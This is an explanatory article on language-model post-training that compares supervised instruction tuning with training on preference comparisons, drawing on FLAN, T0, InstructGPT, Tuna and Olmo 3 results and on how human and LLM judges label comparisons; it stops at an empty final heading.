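# Training language models on preference comparisons, and what it adds to instruction tuning on many tasks

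## Instruction tuning, demonstrations and comparisons

Instruction tuning is a stage of training that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than only continue text. A language model is a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and estimating again. Developers first train it to make these predictions on a vast collection of documents, mostly from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and all later training is called post-training.

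Post-training draws on two kinds of data about how to answer. A demonstration is a prompt with one example answer, which the model learns to reproduce. A comparison is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another language model has marked as better. By 2021, researchers had shown that a model tuned on demonstrations from dozens of datasets, covering several kinds of task, could handle kinds of task it had not been tuned on. That result does not show what comparisons add, and it is easy to credit them with gains that come from better prompts, a wider range of tasks or better example answers.

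### What a base model does with a request

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training. This is a sensible continuation, since many web pages consist of quiz questions, but it doesn't answer the question. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the same behavior in GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, he said, GPT-3 might start on gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is "trying to guess a pattern" in web text.

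*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, includes some of GPT-3's outputs. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When given some code and asked what one list in it was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they add that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. So the model was often able to answer but didn't do so reliably.

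They argue that pretraining optimises a model only to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions. A user can work around this with careful prompting, for instance by first writing out a few questions with their answers, so that the most likely continuation is another answer. A fair account of what later training adds must therefore compare it with a base model prompted this carefully.

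The line between base-model training and instruction tuning has also blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the training data. The developers deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning late in base-model training. A recent base model may therefore have seen many requests with answers before anyone tunes it.

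### Learning from example answers

Supervised instruction tuning, usually shortened to SFT for supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on demonstrations. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the example answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the example answer given the prompt:

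$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model receives the prompt and the example answer so far, and training raises the probability of the example's next token. Lambert explains that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users will ask. They also wrap each message in markers that show who is speaking, and they adjust the parameters in steps roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than in pretraining.

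No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) points out that an average loss of 2.3 per token corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. Over an answer of 50 tokens, this drop of 0.5 per token multiplies the probability of the whole answer by $e^{25}$, or roughly 70 billion, though any one exact wording remains very improbable.

Another limitation of the formula is that it uses only the probability given to the example's own token. At any position, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to a harmless synonym or to a wrong date.

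### Tuning on many kinds of task

SFT on a single task, such as translation, can produce a model for that task. Tuning on many tasks at once, with each phrased as an instruction, also helps the model with tasks outside the training set. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) showed this at Google with a model called FLAN, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*.

They started from a base model of 137 billion parameters and took 62 existing research datasets, which they sorted into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that put the task into ordinary words, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. Up to three of the templates reversed the task, so that a dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment also yielded requests to write a review. They then trained the model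 on all the datasets mixed together, with a randomly chosen template for each example.

The FLAN researchers withheld whole clusters of similar datasets from training, a stricter test than withholding a few datasets. To measure performance on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed every inference dataset, along with the paraphrase datasets, which were very similar. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger, 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. GPT-3 had different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own base model better isolates the effect of instruction tuning, which improved results on most datasets.

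In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues varied task diversity, the range of different kinds of task in the training set. They kept three clusters for testing and trained on one to seven of the others, adding one at a time. Average performance on the unseen clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Each new cluster also added datasets and examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

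Another experiment kept the tasks but removed the instructions. One version of the model was trained on inputs and outputs alone, and another had only the name of the task and dataset added before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The first comparison is slightly unfair because that model was given instructions only during evaluation, but the second suggests that the wording of the tasks matters as well as their number.

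FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Most of these tasks amount to finishing a sentence, and an instruction adds little when the task is already next-token prediction. For models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning made performance on unseen tasks worse. The researchers guessed that learning some forty tasks used up a small model's capacity.

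A second project from the same months casts doubt on that guess. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model called T0 on a similar mixture and held out four kinds of task entirely. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size, and the same training helped even a 3-billion-parameter model. They suggest that their results may differ from the earlier project's because they used a different architecture and pretraining objective, and more varied prompts, written by 36 contributors.

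They tested part of this by varying the number of prompts and datasets. With the datasets and the number of training steps fixed, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Increasing the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55 raised the median on all five held-out datasets tested, but did not consistently make the model less sensitive to prompt wording. In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) later trained on 1,000 tasks and found that model size mattered much less with that many tasks.

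These experiments are good evidence that task diversity improves performance on unseen kinds of task, at least for tasks like those tested. T0's evaluation measured accuracy on every dataset, which requires each question to have a correct answer, and OpenAI judged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that such data do not fully represent how people use deployed models.

### One request, two acceptable answers

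Suppose someone asks for a text message to a neighbour about watering the plants next week. One answer is: "Hi! I'm away next week. Could you water my plants once or twice? No problem at all if you can't." Another is: "Dear neighbour, I am writing to enquire whether you would be available to water my plants during my absence next week. I should be most grateful." Both carry out the request without error, but most people would rather send the first.

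A demonstration for this request would consist of the request and one response, such as the friendly message. SFT raises the probability of that message token by token. If the person writing the examples had been more formal, SFT would have raised the probability of the stiff message instead, and if several writers have different habits, the model learns a mixture of their styles. Nothing in the loss marks the stiff message as worse. Training on the friendly message may even make the stiff one more probable, because the two share a purpose and some words, and both can become more probable while the irrelevant continuations that a base model might have written become less so.

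A comparison contains both messages, with the friendly one marked as chosen and the stiff one as rejected. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) writes SFT data as pairs $(x, y)$ and preference data as triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ is the losing one. Training on the comparison should make the friendly message become more likely relative to the stiff one, whether developers use a separate scoring model, called a reward model, or a direct method such as DPO. Lambert stresses that this signal applies to the response as a whole, whereas SFT works on one token after another, and that it includes negative feedback by showing the model a kind of answer to avoid.

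In some respects a comparison carries less information than a demonstration. It shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good. It also doesn't show why one was preferred. The friendly message is less formal than the stiff one, but it also has an exclamation mark and offers the neighbour a way out, and a single comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. Only many comparisons over varied pairs can show which feature people care about, and if the chosen answers also tend to share an irrelevant feature, the model can learn that too.

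### The usual order of training

InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, then collected comparisons between model outputs and fitted a reward model to them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. These steps took far less computation than pretraining. For the largest model, training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

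SFT has to come before preference training because a base model may reply to a question with more questions, which gives a judge little worth comparing. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which texts went into post-training, describes DPO as a step that typically follows SFT. Since 2022, developers have added a further stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

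For an algebra problem with a known solution, the model generates a group of answers, perhaps eight, and a program compares each final number with the correct one. If three are right, training makes those three more probable and the other five less so. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this stage, scores answers this way, relative to the rest of their group. No person or model has to judge quality, as one would for the message to the neighbour, which a program can't check like this. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with this stage. The developers chose it over human feedback because every prompt allowed an unambiguous check, so they needed no reward model whose errors might swamp the signal.

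According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. Olmo 3 follows the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage for the version that reasons at length before answering.

Recipes vary widely, though. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that developers often skip preference training for reasoning with checkable answers and for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, with a large run of reinforcement learning before the main round of SFT and used preference reward models only at the end. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and then teaching one final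 model to imitate them; Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

Developers no longer rely only on human feedback, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that it "continues to play a central role", alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications of how a model should behave. Models can also replace people in scoring answers. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, an existing reward model rates every new answer, and the developers collect no human labels of their own.

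## The test against tuning on many tasks

By early 2022, there were two established ways to make a base model follow instructions. FLAN and T0 used tuning on public research datasets, while OpenAI trained on people's demonstrations and comparisons. The InstructGPT experiment compared these approaches on the same base model, and much of the belief that comparisons add something to tuning on many tasks comes from it. InstructGPT did much better, but it differed from the other models in more than its use of comparisons.

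### InstructGPT and its rivals

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs. SFT used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and the reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts with ranked outputs. The reinforcement learning stage used an algorithm called PPO and another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Many of the prompts came from customers who typed them into the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for trying out its models, while using an earlier InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations.

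To make the comparison models, the researchers tuned one copy of the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on T0's, with about a million examples each. They saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one whose answers InstructGPT's reward model scored highest. If anything, this helped the comparison models, because the reward model predicted the preferences of the people who would later judge them. The FLAN model's score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped.

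Labelers then compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, GPT-3 at the same size after SFT on OpenAI's demonstrations. The prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. The win rate, the share of prompts on which labelers preferred the model's answer to the baseline's, was 26.8% for the T0 model, 29.8% for the FLAN model and 73.4% for InstructGPT, each give or take 2 points.

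### Two steps in the win rates

The SFT model would score 50% against itself, which places it between InstructGPT and the two models tuned on many tasks, FLAN and T0. The gap can therefore be divided into two steps. The first, from FLAN or T0 to SFT, changes the prompts and example answers without using comparisons. The SFT model was preferred by roughly 70 to 30, although it was trained on about 13,000 prompts and the other models on a million examples. The second step, from SFT to InstructGPT, adds comparisons, and the margin is about the same.

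In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% of the time, give or take 4 points. These figures cover both steps together, so they can't show how much training on comparisons contributed. The split between the two steps is also only approximate. If preferences combined as chess ratings do, by multiplying odds, the two steps would predict wins of about 87% over FLAN and 88% over T0, which is higher than the labelers' actual rates.

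The team also compared these models with plain GPT-3 given a prompt to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's request, and the team used the best result. On a seven-point quality scale, the FLAN and T0 models did about as well as the prompted GPT-3. For these customers' requests, then, training on a million examples of public tasks helped about as much as the prompt did. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

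### How much the prompts explain

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the poorer results of FLAN and T0 to their training data. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers add that public datasets rarely contain a very wide variety of the inputs real users would send, and conclude that FLAN and T0 were "not sufficiently diverse" for models trained on them to do well on customers' prompts.

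This is a good explanation of why SFT beat the rivals, and a later experiment supports it. While choosing data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tuned an earlier Olmo model on a base mix of 100,000 demonstrations, then tried adding one kind of data at a time. Adding FLAN left the model's score at 5.8 on AlpacaEval, a chat test in which a language model picks the better of two answers. Adding WildChat, a collection of real users' requests to a chatbot, raised it to 19.2. FLAN did raise the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 29.5 to 35.0, while WildChat raised it by only about a point. The datasets differed in their example answers as well as their prompts, but none of these runs used preference comparisons, so a model can improve a lot at chat without them.

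That explanation applies less easily to the improvement from SFT to InstructGPT, which is the part that could be due to comparisons. But the prompts changed at this step too. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 SFT prompts (89%), many of which repeated an instruction with different worked examples. Customers wrote 80% of the reward model's prompts, all the prompts used with PPO, and the test prompts. InstructGPT therefore had far more practice than the SFT model on the kind of request in the test, which may account for some of its 73.4%. The missing control is an SFT model trained on demonstrations for the same customer prompts.

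That control would have been expensive, which is one reason to use comparisons. Once trained, a reward model can score answers to prompts for which nobody has written an example answer, and PPO used 31,000 such prompts.

The training and test prompts came from the same source, which also limits how far the result generalises. Testing on customers left out of the training data guards against memorised requests, but those customers still used the Playground for similar purposes. Prompts written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

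More recent work shows how much the source of the training data can matter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. A language model compared each summary with a reference summary. After SFT on Reddit alone, Llama's win rate was about 60% on Reddit and 36% on news. Adding DPO on human comparisons of Reddit summaries raised these figures to 85% and 38%, so almost none of the gain carried over to news. When the SFT demonstrations also covered news, DPO on the same Reddit comparisons raised the news win rate from 57% to 69%. A smaller change of subject lowered performance much less, with a model trained with DPO on an engineering forum losing only about two points on a cooking forum.

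### What improved, and at which step

Labelers also recorded specific faults in each answer. Compared with GPT-3, InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Its answers were also more suitable for a customer assistant. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, it invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

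The drop in invented facts came from training on demonstrations. In the results that OpenAI published alongside the paper, GPT-3 invented facts in 41% of these answers, the SFT model in 8% and InstructGPT in 17%, so the later training on comparisons reversed part of the improvement. One possible reason is that the labelers' demonstrations were short, and a model that writes less has fewer chances to make something up.

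TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, shows the opposite pattern. In the question-and-answer format, the share of true answers rose from 28% for GPT-3 to 52% after SFT and 71% for InstructGPT. But many of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 25% for GPT-3, 27% after SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. This last gain depends on the prompt. When the prompt also included an instruction to answer only when certain, the three figures were 24%, 21% and 32%.

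InstructGPT may also have learned only the tastes of its own labelers, who both supplied the training data and judged the results. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The team also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the original labelers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy in predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% for the labelers used in training to 69.6% for the others. Both checks used contractors from the same two suppliers, so they are stronger evidence against a fit to particular individuals than against a fit to this kind of worker.

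### What the training cost on public benchmarks

InstructGPT's developers found that PPO made the model worse at several standard tasks, and they called this loss an "alignment tax". Their scores for the largest models, with no worked examples in the prompt, show where the loss arose. F1 and BLEU measure how closely an output matches a reference answer or translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
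|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic from a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

On SQuADv2 and translation, most of the drop in score came with PPO. On DROP, most of it came with SFT, except when the prompt included a few worked examples. In that case, the SFT model matched GPT-3 at about 35, and PPO then lowered the score to 28.

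To reduce these losses, the researchers mixed updates into PPO that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, using eight times as many pretraining examples as PPO answers. They call the resulting model InstructGPT. It recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little change in labelers' preferences, but the added updates roughly doubled the training time. On the smallest model, the researchers also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages answers to which the original model assigns low probability. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty didn't restore the benchmark scores, and the answers got lower scores from the reward model.

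OpenAI attributes the alignment tax to aligning the models only on customers' tasks. If that is right, training on comparisons over a wider range of tasks would not necessarily cause the same drop in performance.

### An early control: the same answers without the ranking

InstructGPT's developers never tested whether extra answers would have helped as much as ranked ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a small scale in *Tuna*. They started from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on 52,000 instructions, each with one answer from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They had text-davinci-003 write four more answers per instruction and ranked these by the probability the model assigned to each, adjusted for length.

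One version of Alpaca learned from the ranking, through a loss that penalises the model for giving a lower-ranked answer too high a probability. For the control, the researchers trained the base model on the original answers and the four new ones as ordinary demonstrations. On 80 open-ended questions with GPT-4 as judge, the version trained on rankings beat Alpaca 68% of the time and lost 27%. The control beat Alpaca 42% of the time and lost 53%. So on these questions, the extra answers helped only when the model also learned which were better.

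The results of the other tests are less clear. On 119 held-out tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of instruction datasets, the version with rankings scored 39.4, against 36.0 for Alpaca and 34.7 for the control. But with two worked examples in the prompt, the control scored 45.7 and the version with rankings 43.9. On a set of simple language exercises, extra demonstrations alone produced 2.5 points of the 3.6-point gain.

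The final Tuna model had a second round of training, in which GPT-4 ranked four of the model's own answers to each of 13,000 instructions. It beat Alpaca on 86% of the open-ended questions. This figure would be suspect on its own, because GPT-4 both supplied the training rankings and judged the results, but human annotators who ranked five systems also put Tuna first. The gain on the held-out tasks was much smaller, from 36.0 to 38.7. Li and colleagues also quote results for a version of Alpaca trained with PPO, which won 79% of the open-ended questions but fell from 36.0 to 31.9 on the held-out tasks, a drop much like InstructGPT's alignment tax.

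### Olmo 3 before and after comparisons

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers published scores after each stage of training. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models first write out their reasoning. For the DPO stage, Ettinger and colleagues mostly used pairs in which a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a much weaker model wrote the rejected one. Each cell below gives the score after SFT, then the score after DPO.

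| Benchmark | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7 → 23.5 | 12.7 → 35.2 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 | 66.2 → 70.7 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 14.4 → 22.8 | 15.5 → 33.3 | 43.1 → 45.2 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 51.0 → 69.3 | 69.0 → 82.1 | 88.8 → 89.1 |
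| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 18.0 → 28.4 | 30.6 → 51.1 | 70.5 → 74.5 |
| AGI Eval (exam questions) | 59.2 → 64.0 | 71.7 → 79.4 | 85.9 → 87.8 |
| HumanEvalPlus (coding) | 69.8 → 72.9 | 80.8 → 85.7 | 90.0 → 91.6 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 56.5 → 55.9 | 61.5 → 63.6 | 66.7 → 67.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 | 75.8 → 81.9 |
| IFEval (exact constraints) | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
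| IFBench (exact constraints) | 27.4 → 29.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 | 37.0 → 34.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 16.5 → 20.7 | 23.7 → 28.5 | 33.1 → 37.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 30.0 → 37.9 | 41.3 → 47.9 | 55.7 → 57.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
| SimpleQA (web search) | 74.2 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 85.3 | – |
| LitQA2 (literature search) | 38.0 → 43.3 | 47.6 → 53.3 | – |
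| BFCL (calling software functions) | 48.9 → 49.6 | 57.0 → 58.6 | – |
| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 | 64.8 → 65.3 |

Each Instruct model improved on 18 of 20 benchmarks, and the Think model on 14 of 17. The gains were largest in chat, mathematics and reasoning, and smaller for the Think model, which was already strong after SFT. The models hardly improved at following exact constraints, although this was one of InstructGPT's clearest gains over GPT-3. IFEval scores stayed flat for the Instruct models and fell by three points for the Think model. The 32B Instruct model also lost three points on safety.

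These results differ greatly from the alignment tax of 2022, probably in part because of the prompts. InstructGPT's PPO stage used only customers' requests, whereas Olmo 3's pairs covered mathematics, coding, science and safety as well as chat, and included about 16,000 FLAN prompts for the Instruct models. Task diversity had become part of the comparison data rather than an alternative to it. The algorithm and the base model had also changed, so the contrast can't isolate the prompts' effect.

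The gains in the table could also come simply from training on new answers from a strong model. The developers tested this on a 7B Think model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, with a loss on every benchmark, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9. The model that wrote the chosen answers averaged 83.2, but Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its answers were still weaker than the demonstrations the 7B model had already learned from. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for two 8-billion-parameter models. Imitating the chosen answers made them worse at question answering, while preference training on the same data made them better. Imitation was unlikely to help these models, since the answers came from smaller ones.

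Longer answers may account for some of the improvement in mathematics, because scores on MATH and AIME rise when a model writes more. The developers limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, but only for the chat and multi-turn pairs.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers could replace preference comparisons. On the 7B Think model, DPO raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, reinforcement learning applied directly after SFT raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that the two kinds of training have overlapping effects and that neither fully replaces the other.

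## Collecting comparisons from people and from LLM judges

Developers build a set of comparisons in much the same way whether people or language models do the judging. They choose prompts, sample several answers to each, write criteria for a good answer, collect judgments and check the results. The prompts, the sampled answers and the choice of judge all matter a great deal.

### How labelers ranked InstructGPT's answers

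Before collecting judgments for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts by looking for long shared openings, allowed at most 200 prompts from each customer, and filtered out personal information. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers had to write the first prompts themselves. Some of these were arbitrary tasks, some combined an instruction with several worked examples, and others were based on uses that people described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

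Most of the answers came from models trained on demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with PPO. Labelers considered whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. They had to work out what the user probably wanted, including anything unstated, and skip requests that were too unclear. When the three criteria conflicted, as when a user asked for something dangerous, labelers put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

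For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. A labeler who ranks nine answers reads nine texts, instead of the 72 in 36 separate pairs.

However, 36 pairs from one ranking provide less information than 36 separate judgments. If a labeler ranks answer A above B and B above C, the ranking implies that A beats C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, and about 18.5 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one order. A labeler who misreads one answer can also get up to eight pairs wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

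### What 73% agreement means

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Carelessness is probably not the main reason they disagreed. A second group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, and in an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, the researchers themselves agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

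The agreement rate limits how well any reward model can predict the labels. For a given pair, let $p$ be the share of labelers who would prefer the first answer. Two randomly chosen labelers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The best possible predictor always picks the majority's choice, and it matches a random labeler with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Writing $d = |2p - 1|$ for how lopsided the vote is, the averages over all pairs are:

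$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}$$

Agreement of 72.6% means that $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ is 0.452. Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its average must be between 0.452 and $\sqrt{0.452} \approx 0.672$. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%. It would be 72.6% if labelers were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models may be close to the best possible.

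Disagreement also makes each label less informative. Suppose every pair splits labelers in the same proportion and people slightly prefer some feature, such as a friendly tone. Detecting this preference then takes about $1/(2A - 1)$ times as many labels as it would if everyone agreed with the majority, where $A$ is the agreement rate. At 72.6% agreement, that is 2.2 times as many. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's labelers agreed only 63% of the time on the company's helpfulness data, which would raise the figure to 3.8.

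More labels can average out random errors, but they can't remove a mistake that most judges share. If nearly all judges favoured answers with confident wording, their agreement would make the data look cleaner, but the model would wrongly learn to favour confident wording too. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that labels are right, and this matters even more when the judge is a language model.

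### Asking the users themselves

InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they could misunderstand what a customer wanted. Users know what they meant, and ChatGPT sometimes asks them to choose the better of two answers. But users don't have to choose carefully, and a company can't check whether they do by mixing test questions into requests that users write themselves.

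Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to spot careless users by drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. They model the probability that a user picks the stronger model's answer as:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Here $\mu$ is how often careful judges prefer the stronger model, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from past choices, and the developers then train only on labels from attentive users.

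The method needs an outside estimate of $\mu$, because a fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ makes the same choices on average as a user with $\eta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 1$. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to get this estimate. The method also needs a long history for each user, since a random clicker has a 17% chance of picking the stronger model in at least seven of ten comparisons. More fundamentally, someone with unusual tastes can look careless, so the filter could remove exactly the people whose preferences the paid labelers also missed.

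### Replacing labelers with a language model

In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early use of a language model as a judge, GPT-4 wrote new answers to Alpaca's instructions and rated answers from three models, including its own, on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers trained a small reward model on these ratings. But their main tuned models learned from GPT-4's demonstrations, so the results are better evidence about the effect of better example answers than about the effect of comparisons.

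Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used this approach to build *UltraFeedback*, which became a standard dataset. They collected about 64,000 prompts from existing datasets and sampled four answers to each from a pool of 17 models of varying quality. GPT-4 then scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores. Developers typically turn such scores into a comparison by marking the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

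Tülu 3 used the same procedure on about 271,000 prompts. The answers came from many models, including the one being trained, and GPT-4o scored them on the same four qualities. The set cost about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt. Even one human comparison per prompt would have cost about $350,000, based on the estimate of $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues use.

### Biases of LLM judges

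*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites three systematic biases that Zheng and colleagues found in LLM judges in 2023. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, longer answers, and models similar to themselves. The last bias could directly affect the result when GPT-4 rates its own answers alongside those of two other models, as it did for Peng and colleagues.

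Developers can check for order bias by showing the judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. If it picks the same answer both times, they keep the label. If it picks the answer in the same position both times, its choice depended on position, and they can discard the pair or call it a tie.

Models still often fail this check. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on choosing between two versions of a chatbot's answer that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. When the two answers were swapped, the judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 31% of pairs on average, and even the best judge did so on 24%. A judge that flipped a coin would be inconsistent half the time. These pairs were unusually similar, so the figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary comparisons.

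Another precaution is to ask the judge about each pair many times and take the majority vote. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 judgments per pair from Qwen3-32B, an open model, with the answers in random order. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of the votes on summaries matched the majority.

Neither precaution corrects a bias toward length or style, because the judge can prefer a long answer in either position, 32 times out of 32. To find a length bias, developers have to compare the judge's choices with trusted labels on pairs where the shorter answer is better. They can reduce the risk of self-preference by using a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers, or several unrelated judges. If they do neither, the policy can learn the judge's biases.

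### Repairing weak prompts

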